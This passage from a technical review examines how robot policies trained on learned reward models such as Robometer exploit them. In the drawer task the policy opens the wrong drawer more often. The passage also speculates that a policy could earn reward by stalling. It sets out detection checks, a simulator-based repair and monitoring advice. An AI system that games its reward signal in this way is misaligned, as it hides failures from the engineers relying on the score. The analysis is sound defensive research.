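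The benefit is surprisingly large given that the paper weights each action by e^(0.1r), where r is the score. If r runs from 0 to 1, an action with a score of 1 gets only about 11% more weight than one with a score of 0. Unless the researchers rescaled the score first, the result is weak evidence about how well it separates failures from successes.

### CriticHack: success and wrong-object failures rise together

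A policy can get better at its task while getting worse in one particular way. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated cabinet. The robot was told to open the middle drawer, and success meant opening it at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task.

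The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, with wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. The researchers trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy, averaged over three to five training runs.

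| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer's score increased wrong-object failures in all five runs. Training on true completion increased them by 1.6 points, which is compatible with no change. Since the policy, the task and the learning algorithm were the same, the difference comes from the reward.

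The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers ran policies trained in simulation on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ in wrong-object failures by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is uncertain.

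#### How an accurate score hides the problem

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer separates successes from failures fairly well overall, but barely better than guessing when the failures involve the wrong object. The area under the ROC curve is 0.850 for successes against all failures and 0.539 against wrong-object failures alone.

The first number hides the second because wrong-object failures are a minority. The overall figure is a weighted average:

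overall = λ × (successes against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (successes against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here 72 of the 424 failures do, so λ is 0.17. Successes outscore the other failures with probability 0.914, and 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85. Most of those other failures make little progress, which makes them easy to recognise.

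The researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions to find out what Robometer was responding to. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored near zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.747) than those that had opened the top one (0.602). Robometer detected that a drawer had been opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. This is consistent with its weak results on changed instructions in RoboValue, and it suggests that its faultless success signals in the bowl-lifting experiment may not carry over to other tasks.

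#### Which outcomes training makes more common

Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. If π₀ is the starting policy, π the new one and r the reward, the goal is to maximise

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where KL measures how different the two policies' attempts are and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is an exponential tilt:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·e^(r(τ)/β).

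Each possible attempt τ keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. For an outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, the rate at which log p(c) grows as training begins to have an effect is

average reward of c − average reward of all attempts.

An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt. It does not have to score above success.

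On the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, the tilt would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures, which also look like opening a drawer, from 14% to 23%. The remaining failures would fall from 69% to 47%.

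Under stronger optimisation, the few highest-scoring attempts matter more than the averages. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues let the policy choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random input, so it could easily concentrate on the best-scoring ones. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would notice this problem from the falling success rate, but would have had no such warning in the main experiment, where the training was milder.

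The formula only reweights attempts that the starting policy already makes. Full training can also create new behaviour, so the researchers treat the formula as an approximation. For the main experiment, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the average rise over all eight Robometer runs, including three repeats, was 10.2 points.

#### A check before training

The formula leads to a test that needs only the starting policy:

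1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose between the cubes mainly by position, so the comparison for this task is between stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

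Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from one of the two positions, which allowed a good test of the theory. With a near-red decoy in the higher-scoring position, stacks of the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacks of the target 0.55. The researchers predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would increase, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase when the cubes swapped places, and wrong-object stacks disappeared. Wrong-object stacks also disappeared, as predicted, in a third arrangement that mixed near-red and blue decoys.

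The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos.

An engineer could also apply the formula to failures other than wrong objects. For rollouts like C, the engineer would check whether a drop followed by the usual motion scores above the average attempt. However, the check covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label and that the starting policy already produces.

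#### A repair that needs a simulator

The repair removes the reward for moving objects that the instruction does not name. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives, puts the unnamed objects back where they started, and renders new images for Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction did not name it, the new images show the arm where it was in the original frames but the upper drawer in its starting position.

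This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, both close to the changes seen with the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the decoy. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

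When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased, so resetting the objects made the difference. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

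Other remedies were less convenient or did not work. Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse. A small classifier worked, but training it required hundreds of attempts with outcomes labelled by the simulator.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs the position of every object and a way to redraw the scene, so it suits policies that train in simulation. It would be wrong for a task that requires the robot to move an unnamed obstacle. It also would not fix rollout C, because the cup is the named object and stays where it fell.

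### Whether a policy would exploit elapsed time

In CriticHack, the policy exploited the learned score by making a familiar motion on the wrong object, the upper drawer. Every drawer attempt lasted 300 steps, and Robometer always received frames from the same eight moments. A score based only on elapsed time would therefore have been equal for every attempt and could not have favoured the upper drawer.

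A direct test of whether a policy exploits elapsed time would need episodes whose length depends on what the robot does and a score known to rise with playback, such as TOPReward-32B's on the tasks where it kept rising when the video was played backwards. Researchers could train one policy on this score, another on the time-only baseline and a third on true success, all with level rewards and the same starting policy. The most informative measurement would be the time between the last real change in the task and the end of the episode. If this time grew for the policies trained on the learned score and the time-only baseline, but stayed short for the one trained on true success, the policy trained on the learned score would be earning reward by waiting.

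Repeating the experiment with fixed-length episodes would help confirm the cause. Based on the arithmetic of the time-only baseline, stalling should then bring no advantage, because the part of the score that tracks elapsed time would add the same amount to every attempt. Learning could still be slow if the part of the score that depends on the task is small.

### What to monitor during training

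Neither the learned reward nor the success rate is enough to monitor a policy. In the drawer experiment, Robometer's average score and the success rate both rose whether policies were trained on Robometer or on true completion, but the two groups of policies failed in different ways.

Engineers should therefore measure outcomes without using the reward model. In simulation, they can determine outcomes from the positions of the objects. On a real robot, they can use a sensor or have a person judge the videos, preferably without seeing the scores. They should also keep the test scenes the same throughout training so they can track how the result in each scene changes. When Luo and colleagues did this with a second starting policy, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

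The labels should separate the same kinds of failure as the tests on recorded attempts. Side effects should be counted separately, including those in successful attempts, because a robot that opens both drawers has completed the task and so does not appear among the wrong-object failures. Training on Robometer's score raised the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer further by 15.7 points, compared with 5.0 points for training on true completion. If episode length can vary, it also helps to record how long the robot continues after the last real change in the scene.

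Engineers can also compare the average score of each kind of failure with the average score of all attempts. A kind of failure that scores above the overall average is likely to become more common, so engineers can notice the problem before the failure counts change. They need to repeat the comparison at every checkpoint because the overall average changes as the policy improves.

Small trials will miss changes that matter. In an earlier robot trial with 40 attempts per policy, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance. The later trial used 120 attempts per condition, and its uncertainty interval was still wide. A team that can run only a few dozen attempts should watch the video of every high-scoring failure, because further training will favour those attempts.
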